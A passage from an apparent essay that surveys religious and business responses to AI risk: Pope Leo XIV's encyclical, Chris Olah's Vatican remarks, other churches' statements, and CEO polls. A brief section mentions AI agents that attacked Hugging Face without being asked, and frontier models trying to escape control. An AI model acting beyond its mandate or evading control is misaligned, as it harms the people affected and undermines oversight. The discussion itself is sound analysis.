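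Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point when he spoke at the encyclical's presentation (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He said that people understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, whereas models are "grown" and remain partly mysterious even to those who train them. Olah leads a team that tries to work out what happens inside the models, so he is well placed to judge how much is understood. Leo also comes closest in paragraph 98 to the supporters of a prohibition, who start from the same lack of understanding and conclude that nobody could control a superintelligence.

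Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems imitate intelligence without having experience or a conscience. According to the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page, a short official guide to the encyclical, a system without experiences, values or feelings should not take on a role of responsibility. A machine that wrongly refuses someone medical care can't regret it or answer for it in court, so a person has to be responsible for the decision.

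Olah's account of his research is harder to fit with paragraph 99. He told the Vatican audience that his team finds "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he doesn't know what this means. A state that functionally mirrors fear affects the model's behaviour somewhat as fear affects ours, but it may do so without the model feeling anything. Leo could therefore accept Olah's findings and still deny that the model experiences anything.

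But there is some tension between Leo's claim in paragraph 98 that people understand these systems poorly and his certainty in paragraph 99 that the systems experience nothing. His certainty comes from Catholic philosophy, which holds that a human mind belongs to a living body with a soul, and not from anything researchers have seen inside a model. Readers who don't share that philosophy will find paragraph 98 much more convincing than paragraph 99.

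In paragraph 104, Leo rejects the idea that technology is neutral, as Francis did in his 2015 environmental encyclical. An AI system's designers make moral choices before anyone uses it, such as which data to train it on and which mistakes to tolerate, so whether it does good or harm doesn't depend only on the user, as it would with a kitchen knife. At the presentation, Leo spoke of algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security because of data "tainted by prejudice and injustice". A clerk using such a system will turn the wrong people away even with the best intentions.

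If this is right, rules about use are not enough, and designers share the blame for what their systems do. Lord Clement-Jones reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence, but Leo's reasoning also applies to a hospital's scheduling software.

### A slower pace, and whose morality

In paragraph 106, Leo argues that a slower pace can be a form of responsible care. People who want AI to advance quickly often see only the harm in delay, such as cures and income that arrive late. Leo doesn't deny that harm. He told the audience at the presentation that he had listened to engineers working on technologies "capable of alleviating immense suffering", but had also heard "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made". Consulting such people takes time, and legislators and teachers who first encounter a new system after its release can do little more than react to it.

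The argument works well for particular uses. A government might reasonably speed up a tool that detects cancer and hold back one that chooses military targets. The argument is harder to apply to frontier AI, because the same general-purpose model may help with both. Slowing the model also slows cancer research, so anyone who proposes it has to show that the benefits of caution outweigh that loss.

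Paragraph 107, on alignment, is probably Leo's most original contribution to the debate on AI risk. Leo objects that aligning AI with a morality is not enough if a few people decide what that morality is. If alignment researchers succeed completely, the system will do exactly what its makers want, and if those makers are a handful of executives, they will become more powerful.

A person might ask a chatbot whether to forgive a violent father or turn off a relative's life support. The company that made the chatbot has trained it to answer according to certain values. Its answers to millions of people may be sensible, but one small group will have influenced all of them, and no priest, newspaper or school has had that kind of reach.

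Philosophers have raised the problem before. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind argued in 2020 that alignment has a technical part, getting values into a system, and a moral part, deciding on the values. He suggested looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. Leo puts more weight on who takes part in the decision. The encyclical contrasts the Tower of Babel with the biblical story of Jerusalem's rebuilding under Nehemiah, in which different families each repaired a stretch of the city's wall.

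AI companies accept much of this in principle. Olah said that the choice of a model's character belongs to the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large. Wagman (2026) noted in a 30 May opinion piece that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't think AI leaders like himself should decide the technology's future. In practice, they mostly still decide it. Fr. McGuire contributed to the document that sets out Claude's values, but Anthropic decided whom to ask and which advice to take. The company came closer to public debate in 2023, when it had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an experimental model. This showed that ordinary people can choose such principles, though all the participants came from one country.

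Leo's demand for wider participation carries a risk for him, because public debate in many countries would produce AI that gives advice on abortion or assisted dying in ways the Church condemns. The Church doesn't believe that a majority can make something right. Leo could reply as John Paul II did about democracy in 1991, when he praised it for letting citizens share in political choices but insisted that it still needs true values. The Church can therefore support the debate and argue for its own side within it, though it may not like the result.

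### What "disarm" means

Leo's best-known demand is that AI be "disarmed", which he explains in paragraph 110. At the presentation, he admitted that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention. He said that disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He wasn't asking anyone to scrap AI, and he added that disarming it is "not enough" and that we "must build".

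He compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The Holy See, the Church's central government, ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons on the day it opened for signature in September 2017. But Leo also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. His comparison therefore fits the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty better than it fits a ban. Under that treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, but kept the right to build nuclear power stations.

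AI would be harder to divide in this way. A bomb needs uranium enriched far beyond the level used in an ordinary power station, and inspectors can measure the enrichment. Nobody has an equally good way to measure whether a model serves the common good or domination, and often the same model will serve either, depending on who uses it. The nuclear record is itself discouraging, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that the Holy See promptly ratified.

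"Disarm" is most literal in the chapter on war. According to the Vatican guide, Leo fears that new weapons will make life-and-death decisions automatic and impersonal, when such decisions require moral responsibility. Armies would value the effectiveness of their weapons above moral judgment, and military results above human lives. Leo wants people to resist this by practising justice, talking to opponents and seeing war from the victims' side. He also asks them to disarm their own words. These demands on everyone's conscience are less specific than the ban on autonomous weapons that Francis had proposed to the G7.

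Defence officials will ask what happens if only the conscientious side disarms. Catholic teaching allows states to defend themselves, and an army whose officers approve every strike may lose to one whose machines strike without approval. According to the guide, Leo calls for "a healthy realism" rather than idealism, but realism would seem to require an agreement that binds both sides and that each can check. Rivals have some selfish reasons, as well as moral ones, to agree to keep humans making the decisions, because an army that can't predict its own weapons may hit its own troops or start a war it didn't want.

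### Work, dependence and the wish to outgrow humanity

Economists who worry about AI and work tend to focus on wages and unemployment. Leo shares that concern, but according to the Vatican guide he also worries that work may lose its human and relational value when efficiency becomes the main standard. John Paul II argued in a 1981 encyclical that work matters above all because it helps workers develop and become part of a community. On this view, a government that replaced every lost wage with a monthly payment would solve only part of the problem.

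The same chapter covers truth and freedom. Leo asks for education that teaches people to tell true from false at a time when anyone can manipulate almost anything. He also warns about digital dependence, which lets companies collect huge amounts of data about people. Besides education, he wants just rules and shared responsibility. These requests are familiar from ten years of argument about social media. They are linked by his claim, repeated in his address, that nobody can be "reduced to productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data".

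That claim also explains why he spends paragraphs 115 to 117 on transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, weak memory and death. Some people in the AI world hope that humans will merge with machines or be replaced by better minds, and anyone with that hope would not regard the end of ordinary humanity as a catastrophe. Leo criticises the whole ambition. According to the guide, he believes human greatness lies in freedom, love and grace, not in technical power.

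A transhumanist could answer that Catholics run hospitals and wear glasses, so they can't object to overcoming human limits in general. The Church usually replies that medicine restores people to health, while transhumanists want to replace the kind of being that people are. This distinction isn't always clear, since vaccines give healthy people a protection they weren't born with. The disagreement also affects which AI outcomes count as safe. An alignment researcher might consider a future safe if machines did all the work, made the important decisions and kept everyone comfortable, but Leo would consider that future a defeat.

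### Chris Olah at the Vatican

Leo presented the encyclical in the Vatican's New Synod Hall on 25 May 2026. *Pope Leo XIV unveils first encyclical with call to 'disarm' AI* (Colsy, 2026) reports that Cardinals Pietro Parolin, Víctor Manuel Fernández and Michael Czerny were there with him. The most surprising speaker was Olah, whom Fortune (2026) described as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire co-founder of one of the world's most valuable AI companies.

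Olah began by admitting that every frontier AI company, including Anthropic, works under pressures that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named money, the race to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. Good intentions don't remove these pressures, so he wanted "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".

Olah then raised three subjects with the Church. The first, which Reuters' *Anthropic's Olah says AI must be guided from outside Big Tech* (2026) emphasised, was the "real possibility" that AI will displace human labour on a very large scale. He thought it would be even harder to share the gains with the rest of the world, because a few wealthy countries develop nearly all AI, and he said that no mechanism for sharing them exists. The second was what a good life looks like for people and families when AI is everywhere, and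 the third was the nature of the models themselves. He didn't mention extinction, although his employer's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on it.

Leo XIV thanked Olah by name and accepted his invitation "to walk together". He called it a sign of hope that people so different could listen to one another.

This invites cynicism. Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and a seat beside the pope is valuable to a company that sells itself as the responsible one. Olah's confession also carried little risk, since he admitted to pressures and not to any particular wrong, though it gave critics a sentence they can quote against Anthropic for years. If the company's incentives can distort its judgment, they can also distort its judgment about which critics to listen to. The natural conclusion is that outsiders need power over the companies as well as a voice. Olah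 was vaguer about this, and appealed to governments only as one group among several who should "push events in a better direction".

### What Leo has said about extinction, loss of control and a pause

Leo did not mention human extinction or superintelligence in his address at the presentation, and neither appears in the Vatican's guide to the encyclical. He compared AI with nuclear weapons to argue that every great technical power needs moral judgment and public control.

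The most direct Vatican passage on the subject predates his papacy. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the two Vatican offices reported that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could threaten whole regions or even humanity's survival, and wrote that the danger deserves serious attention. They based this on weapons, reasoning that machines that can kill precisely on their own are only a small step from machines that can destroy on a large scale. Most alignment researchers worry more about a different scenario, in which a system that nobody meant as a weapon escapes control.

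Leo told the audience in May that he had heard troubling reports of increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He was warning about loss of control in the ordinary sense, but only over weapons. Paragraph 98 is relevant to loss of control more broadly, because people will struggle to correct a system that they don't understand.

*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) appeared in the Jesuit magazine America eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the magazine's summary, Leo was talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium". If that claim rests on paragraph 106, it goes too far, because a slower pace is not a pause. In his May address, Leo said "Let's not fear artificial intelligence" and asked for neither a pause nor a prohibition. His adviser Paolo Benanti did sign the call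 to prohibit superintelligence, but that doesn't commit Leo to it.

The Vatican now has a commission on AI, and Leo has continued to speak on the subject. He addressed legislators in August 2026 and spoke in Paris on 25 September at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. *Viaje Apostólico a Francia* (Leo XIV, 2026), the Spanish text of the UNESCO speech, quotes his encyclical's description of the common good as the "social form of dignity". According to Euronews' *Pope* (2026), he warned that AI must not become an instrument of "domination and injustice", repeating part of his definition of disarming.

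Most of the press coverage of Pope Leo's speech in Paris was about meaning and dignity. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that AI can find correlations in data but can't tell people what life means. He also complained that people set dignity aside for efficiency and productivity (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*). He said that AI worsens the spread of false information, and asked governments to protect the young and their freedom to think for themselves (Gondola, 2026, *XIV.Leó pápa a fiatalok megóvását szorgalmazta a mesterséges intelligenciával szemben*). The delegates gave him a standing ovation. His emphasis had hardly changed since May, although researchers' warnings of extinction filled the news in the month of his speech.

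### Is he worried about the right things?

People who fear an existential catastrophe can complain that Leo treats AI as an instrument that somebody uses to dominate, exclude or kill others. They fear a system that acts for itself, without anyone using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were a small example, since OpenAI hadn't asked them to. Paragraph 99 may even give false comfort. The Vatican's guide states that AI "cannot" assume supremacy over human intelligence, which is consistent with everything Leo teaches as a claim about dignity but would be unsafe to rely on as a prediction. Chess programs have no experience or conscience, yet they have been beating human champions for decades. An AI system would need only skill and a badly chosen goal to be dangerous.

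Leo's defenders have a partial reply, which is that slower development, public control and human responsibility for grave decisions would help whether the threat of domination came from people or from a runaway AI system. A country that had followed his remedies would have fewer poorly understood agents with access to the internet. But a government persuaded only by Leo might focus on biased algorithms, schools and jobs, and put very little effort into testing whether frontier models try to escape control.

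Legislators complain, more practically, that "disarm" gives them nothing to enforce. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which inspectors could in principle check. Leo's admission that the Church has no technical answers is modest and sensible, and *Rerum Novarum* contained no draft factory laws either. But without technical detail, companies and governments with opposite policies can all claim to agree with him. Olah, for example, praised the encyclical while his company continued to train larger models.

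Theologians have their own reasons to press Leo. They have disagreed for centuries about what it means that God made humans in his image. *In Our Image* (2002), by the theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld, sorts their answers into three kinds: the image lies in a human capacity such as reason, in the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf, or in relationships. If human dignity rests on reason, every improvement in AI seems to threaten it, and the Church has to keep explaining why the latest machine doesn't really think. Herzfeld prefers the answer based on relationships. Leo took a similar view at the presentation when he spoke of people serving one another and seeking God. This position is easier to defend because dignity then doesn't depend on intelligence, so a person with severe dementia keeps it and a machine can't gain it by becoming more capable.

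Another difficulty comes from subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher authority should leave to families, towns and associations whatever they can do well themselves. Leo's guide lists it among the foundations of his argument, and it supports his view that a few companies shouldn't decide for everyone. Yet one town or country can't slow frontier AI when the developers can move elsewhere. The principle allows a higher authority to step in where smaller ones can't cope, and John XXIII used that reasoning in 1963 to argue for a worldwide public authority. Applied to AI, it would justify an international regulator with access to the largest data centres. But the regulator's officials would be another small group with a great deal of power over the technology and a say in everyone's morality.

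## What other churches and faiths have said

Few believers outside the Catholic Church have a leader whose teaching they should presume to be right, as Catholics have the pope. The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, but its congregations govern themselves. Delegates to its annual meeting pass resolutions, but a former head of its ethics commission wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that these are "not binding on the conscience" of any member. Sunni Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists have no worldwide authority. Rabbis and imams who sign statements on AI commit only themselves or, at most, the organisations they lead.

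The president and apostles of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints can instruct all of its nearly 18 million members. In December 2025, senior leaders added four principles to the church's General Handbook on how members use AI in church assignments, according to Deseret News (2026), a newspaper the church owns. *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate set of rules for employees, requires that a working group review anything the public will see and that AI "support and not supplant" people's connection with God. These rules are binding, but they cover only the church's own work. Religious leaders' warnings about superintelligence come in letters and speeches, which are not binding.

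### Warnings about machines nobody can control

Some of the strongest statements come from American evangelicals who otherwise want AI to advance quickly. On 21 May 2025 they addressed an open letter to President Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, which the Future of Life Institute published. The leading signers were Johnnie Moore, who had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at his first inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The thirty or so other signers include a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father" and the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

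The signers want AI tools that cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also tell Trump that America must win the AI race and that they don't want it to slow down. They ask him for an advisory council, including ethicists and people of faith, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

These wishes are compatible only if a country can win the race with tools alone. The signers might answer that China would gain nothing from a machine it couldn't control, as Alex Sobel argued about Britain's rivals. But they don't explain what America should do if its own companies come close to building such a machine while racing as hard as they can. Five months later, Moore went further and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. In its press release, he repeated the letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines almost word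 for word and added that creating them would be "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", as Hardin quotes him.

In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in asking Congress to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. States could use their power to regulate AI to restrict frontier models, but the association wrote mainly about schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes.

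The Future of Life Institute has taken part in many of the religious discussions of advanced AI. In February 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, spoke on an online panel about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of 356 Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other churches with more than 580 million members, hosted the panel, and over 200 people attended, according to its *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026). In July 2025 the institute held a consultation with African churches, where a Nigerian clergyman described a coalition of Christians and Muslims whose work on AI had drawn in 500 religious leaders, policymakers and lawyers (World Council of Churches, 2025). In June 2026 the institute's religion project gathered leaders of several faiths in Washington to discuss the papal encyclical,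 as Vish and Khan (2026) recount in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*.

Clergy who learn about the danger in this way can't add an independent estimate of it. Jerry Pillay, the World Council's general secretary, was careful not to offer one when he addressed an interfaith council in June 2026. He noted only that many AI pioneers had themselves warned of "potentially existential risks" (World Council of Churches, 2026).

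Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, has come closer than most religious leaders to voicing the fears of alignment researchers. He warned that AI could endanger humanity's existence if it learns to improve itself, according to a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, archived by News Sniffer. He was more cautious about AI seizing power, and spoke of "dystopian horror stories" on a subject people don't yet fully understand. *Патриарх Кирилл предрек апокалипсис* (www1.ru, 2024) reports that at a forum in St Petersburg in September 2024 he tied the danger to faith, foreseeing a possible apocalypse if humanity loses its religious and moral values.

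UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet with every reason to be hostile to Kirill, reports that he calls AI "more dangerous than nuclear energy" and wants strict state and public control over a sovereign Russian AI. Such control might keep Western companies' values out of Russian chatbots, but it would do nothing about the danger he described, because a self-improving system would be no safer under Russian control.

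### Weapons, work and inequality

Most religious statements are about harms that people can already see. In June 2023 the central committee of the World Council of Churches (2023) invited member churches, over which the council has no power, to press their governments for "swift action" on regulation. Three years later Pillay listed the harms: lost jobs, damage to children's mental health and relationships, disinformation, surveillance by authoritarian states, AI's use of electricity and water, and the concentration of wealth among very few people.

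Some church leaders are most concerned about inequality. Forty-five church leaders, theologians and academics met in South Korea in August 2025 and called for a "spiritual revolution" against technology's role in widening it, according to the World Council of Churches' *Náboženská společenství se shodla na naléhavé výzvě přesměrovat AI* (2025).

Pillay was most specific about weapons. He supports a ban on fully autonomous ones. Whenever an army uses AI, he wants somebody to be able to interrupt the system at any stage, the soldiers operating it to understand what it can and can't do, and a person to answer for any harm. He called the campaign for a ban "the most concrete expression" of Pope Leo's call to disarm AI.

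But the World Council has also joined more than 100 other organisations in a much broader demand, Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* reports. They asked companies and states to halt the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The halt would cover even systems that only advise an officer, including when the officer meets all three of Pillay's conditions. One reason for such a broad halt is that an officer with a few seconds to approve a machine's list of targets may approve all of it. Letman's (2026) *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* reports that religious groups have also renewed their calls for nuclear disarmament as AI complicates the nuclear threat.

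The Church of England has said more about work. The Church of England (2024) reports that its governing body, the General Synod, overwhelmingly affirmed the "dignity and value of purposeful work – whether paid or unpaid" in February 2024. Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, returned to the subject on 5 June 2026 in a House of Lords debate she had secured. An archbishop can't instruct Anglicans in other countries, or even most of those in England, on such a matter, but she sits in Parliament and can vote on laws.

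Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury and a former chief nurse, praised AI that makes childbirth safer. She said that un-inventing AI was not an option, and her main request was that it be developed "with us and for us - at a human pace, with human objectives" (Archbishop of Canterbury, 2026). She worried about young people who can't find work, and about chatbots that role-play rape and child abuse with few safeguards. She called existing rules on abusive chatbots "wholly inadequate" but didn't propose new ones.

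Some of Mullally's evidence was old. She told the Lords that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time, which matches figures the start-up Vectara published in 2023, several generations of models earlier. Anglican.Ink's *Mullally to the Lords on AI* (2026) complains of a "telling silence on war". She did ask what AI would mean for warfare, but only in half a sentence, although the pope had given the question a chapter eleven days before.

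Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople warned in Athens in May 2025 of an "impending robotocracy", Newsday (2025) reports. The harms he lists are invasions of privacy, rising inequality and damage to institutions. In Orthodox Times' *Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew on AI* (2026), he asks for respect for individual dignity and fundamental freedoms, and for schools that help children discover spiritual values. Bartholomew is first among equals and can't give orders to other patriarchs, though journalists often call him the spiritual leader of the world's Orthodox Christians, and Kirill's Russian Orthodox Church broke communion with him in 2018.

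### Churches that mainly want to use it well

For many churches, the pressing question is how pastors may use chatbots. Southern Baptist leaders, including the heads of the denomination's six seminaries, addressed it in Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (June 2026). They accept AI as an aid to research and writing if ministers are open about using it, check its output and never pass off its work as their own. In their view, AI must not replace counselling, and ministers should be very careful about uploading their members' personal details. The leaders don't discuss loss of control over AI or ask anything of AI companies.

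Latter-day Saint leaders are even more positive about AI. The apostle David Bednar teaches that God is using new technology, including AI, to speed up his work before the end of the world, according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. His colleague Gerrit Gong is less comfortable with how companies develop AI. In Athens in May 2026, he warned that a "winner takes all" race could separate AI from human dignity and morality, according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026).

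Some other churches are still undecided about AI. In June 2026, the Anglican Church of Canada's council voted for a working group to draft the terms of reference for a task force that would study the issue, according to *Task force to consider church AI policy* (Frankling, 2026).

### God's image and God's control

Christians and Jews usually start from the verse in Genesis in which God creates human beings in his own image. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention concluded from this verse, much as Noreen Herzfeld does, that human value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". They asked governments and companies to develop and regulate AI "with the utmost care and discernment".

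Latter-day Saints give a different reason. They believe that people were eternal intelligences before God organised them as his spirit children, so AI is a different kind of thing from a person. Gong adds that algorithms "do not love, bless or relate to us by divine covenant" (Deseret News, 2025). Muslims can appeal to the Quran's description of human beings as God's deputies on earth, who must look after what he has entrusted to them. Buddhists don't believe in a creator, so they can't argue that people are made in God's image. Their ethics is about the suffering of all sentient beings, which might include a machine if one ever came to feel.

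This could matter for the latest interfaith statement, a declaration against giving AI the legal status of a person. More than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders have signed it, Crossmap News' *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) reported in December. Someone who thinks only God can make a person will always oppose AI personhood, while a Buddhist might first want to know whether the machine can suffer. Pillay, like Leo, objects on grounds that don't depend on theology, because a machine can't be held responsible for the harm it does.

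In the same 2023 resolution, Southern Baptists confessed that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology can "usurp the sovereignty and power of God". A Baptist could take this as an assurance that AI will never destroy humanity against God's will, which may make extinction seem less urgent than deception or greed. The belief gives Baptists no reason to be careless, though, because the delegates also wrote that human sin has affected how people build and use technology, and that people alone bear moral responsibility for it.

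### Do the faiths speak with one voice?

Marianna Richardson argues in *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm* (Richardson, 2026) that religious traditions share one concern, that technology must serve human beings and not replace them. She first asked Anthropic's Claude to summarise the religions' positions and found some of its answers wrong. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the Lutheran bishop who moderates the central committee of the World Council of Churches, said that Pope Leo speaks for all Christians on such issues, according to e-cirkev.cz's *Moderator's Address* (2026).

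Richardson is right about the principle, and Vatican officials have collected signatures for a similar one. The Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah and a member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023. Mullally's predecessor, Justin Welby, signed on 30 April 2024, according to Light of Truth's *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome call for AI ethics*. Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders signed in Hiroshima that July. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that Christian and Jewish leaders also met in Rome in 2025 and agreed that AI must stay under human control.

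These religious leaders disagree about policy. Leo and Mullally want a slower or more human pace, while the evangelicals who wrote to Trump want the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly". The World Council wants uniform global regulation, and Kirill wants a sovereign AI under Russian control. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) says that Trump's order on American leadership in AI "aligns with the focus of religious leaders", apart from its national scope. Bedford-Strohm, who told the World Council that data corporations had become like monopolies (World Council of Churches, 2026), would probably disagree. At a conference of several American denominations in September 2025, participants agreed that the church can't ignore AI, according to Episcopal News Service's *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational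 conference* (2025).

These differences matter more now that AI companies are asking clergy for advice. Anthropic and OpenAI sent people to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with religious leaders in New York in spring 2026, Arab Times (2026) reports. A company that wants religious approval for moving fast and a campaigner who wants a ban can each find a pastor who agrees.

### What churchgoers think

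A cleric's signature is also weak evidence of what churchgoers believe. A 2026 study by Lifeway Research, part of the Southern Baptists' publishing house, found that 61% of American Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% were not, and 11% weren't sure.

The question was about the faith, not human survival. A churchgoer who dislikes computer-written sermons would count as concerned, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe but trusts that the church will endure could truthfully answer no. The figures also cover only Protestant churchgoers in one country, so they can't show whether Muslims, Jews or Hindus share the worries of the leaders who sign on their behalf.

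## The case for managing the risk while adopting AI: business leaders outside the industry

Business executives outside the AI industry usually hold that the dangers are real, but that a company has to adopt AI anyway and control the risks it can see, such as leaked data, fraud and bad advice to customers. Nearly seven in ten chief executives surveyed by the advisory firm Teneo planned to raise their AI spending in 2026, according to Business Report's *Survey finds a growing gap between AI enthusiasm and performance*, although fewer than half said their current projects had returned more than they cost.

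### The Yale poll of June 2023

In June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management polled business leaders at an online event. Egan reported for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 119 chief executives responded, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Of these, 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said it could in ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

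The 42% who saw a danger were about 50 people. They had chosen to attend an event about AI while extinction was in the news, so they may not be typical of business leaders. They also said only that AI *could* destroy humanity, not how likely this was. None of the answers that Egan lists fit someone who thought a catastrophe was possible but not before 2040.

Sonnenfeld also asked whether people were overstating the potential catastrophe. Egan reports that 42% said yes and 58% said no. If those figures are right, at least 16% of the executives believed both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. They might have been thinking of a milder catastrophe, such as mass unemployment. But Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports the reverse, that 42% expected AI could be catastrophic and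 58% disagreed. That is much more consistent with the answers to the first question. One of the two reports has probably swapped the figures.

Sonnenfeld told CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later, in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) urged readers to move past both the hype and the "alarmist fatalism". They reported other results from the same summit but left out the 42%. In most of the article, executives describe how they use AI. Thomas Wilson of the insurer Allstate used it to set prices and detect fraud, and Robert Bradway of the drug company Amgen used it to discard unpromising molecules earlier.

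These two accounts of the summit are compatible. Human extinction would be no less likely if Allstate stopped using AI to detect fraud, so even an executive who feared extinction had a business reason to keep using it.

Sonnenfeld's later polls were mostly about other things. In June 2024, 85% of the chief executives polled wanted stronger regulation of social media, according to Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation*. In September 2025, 73% of those polled thought American free-market capitalism could compete with the Chinese system in the AI race, according to Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies*. Neither article mentions a question about extinction, so it is hard to tell whether executives' fear of it has changed since 2023.

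### What executives mean by AI risk

Executives now rank AI among their greatest worries, but mostly as a danger to their own companies. The Conference Board, a business research group, asks American chief executives every quarter about the main risks to their industries. In February 2026, 60% of the 142 respondents named AI or new technology, up from 53% a quarter earlier, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). AI topped the list for the first time.

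Yet the same executives had grown more confident. The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence* shows its confidence measure rising from 48 to 59, where anything above 50 is positive, and the share who planned to raise capital spending growing from 22% to 35%. People who expected AI to cause a catastrophe soon would be unlikely to answer like this. CIO Dive explains the worry as a fear of investing too little in AI and falling behind rivals, or investing too much and angering shareholders with a poor return. Investors were also nervous. Axios noted that even an announcement by a trucking firm that used to sell karaoke machines could make a stock fall sharply.

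In another Conference Board survey, published in January 2026, 38% of American chief executives expected AI to affect their companies negatively that year, the highest share in the world, HR Dive reports. The Conference Board surveyed more than 1,700 executives, including over 750 chief executives, according to Fox Business' *US CEOs fear economic uncertainty more than their global peers*.

The Conference Board surveyed 131 Fortune 500 chief executives between 21 September and 5 October, shortly after the heads of AI companies had called for slower development. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reports that respondents' concern about AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics had risen significantly in three months, and that 94% put cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. The survey's measure of CEO confidence fell to 46, partly because of energy prices.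 Even so, 89% planned to maintain or increase their capital investment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026).

The accounting firm KPMG got similar answers from 400 chief executives of large American companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, reports that 85% expected cybercrime to affect their company's prosperity over the next three years, a larger share than for inflation or geopolitics. Asked what made it difficult to introduce AI, 56% named cybersecurity, more than named ethics. The executives were thinking of both criminals who use AI to trick employees and their own AI agents mishandling private data.

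Executives are also less likely than Pope Leo to treat lost jobs as a danger, since they often buy AI partly to reduce their payroll. In KPMG's survey, 53% planned staff reductions in some areas because of AI, up from 35% a year earlier. But 89% expected to employ more people overall within three years, most of them by less than 5%. Tim Walsh, who runs KPMG in the US, agreed with the direction of the workforce figures but advised discounting the percentages.

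The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, asks about risks to the whole world rather than to the respondent's company. Journalists sometimes present its survey as a poll of executives, as in the headline of Small (2026), *This Is the No. 1 Thing 1,300 Business Leaders Are Worried About*, but the article itself describes the respondents as "global leaders and experts". The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) asked them to pick the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". Only 4% chose "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which ranked eighth.

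The forum also asks how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* reports that AI came 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk. AI could rank eighth for 2026 but 30th over two years because the first ranking is by likelihood and the second by severity. Respondents evidently expect most of the damage later. The forum discusses AI's long-term risks under labour markets, society and military use, so respondents don't all have loss of control in mind.

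### Why a company might adopt AI anyway

A company outside the AI industry can't decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. If a supermarket chain gave up AI, the frontier developers would still train their next models on schedule, and the chain's competitors would take some of its customers. But the chain can prevent harm to customers this year by setting good rules for which data a model may see, which decisions need a person and who answers for mistakes. Many companies have experience with this kind of control. In 2011, for example, the US Federal Reserve told banks to have their financial models checked by people who hadn't built them, and a bank can apply the same rule to a chatbot.

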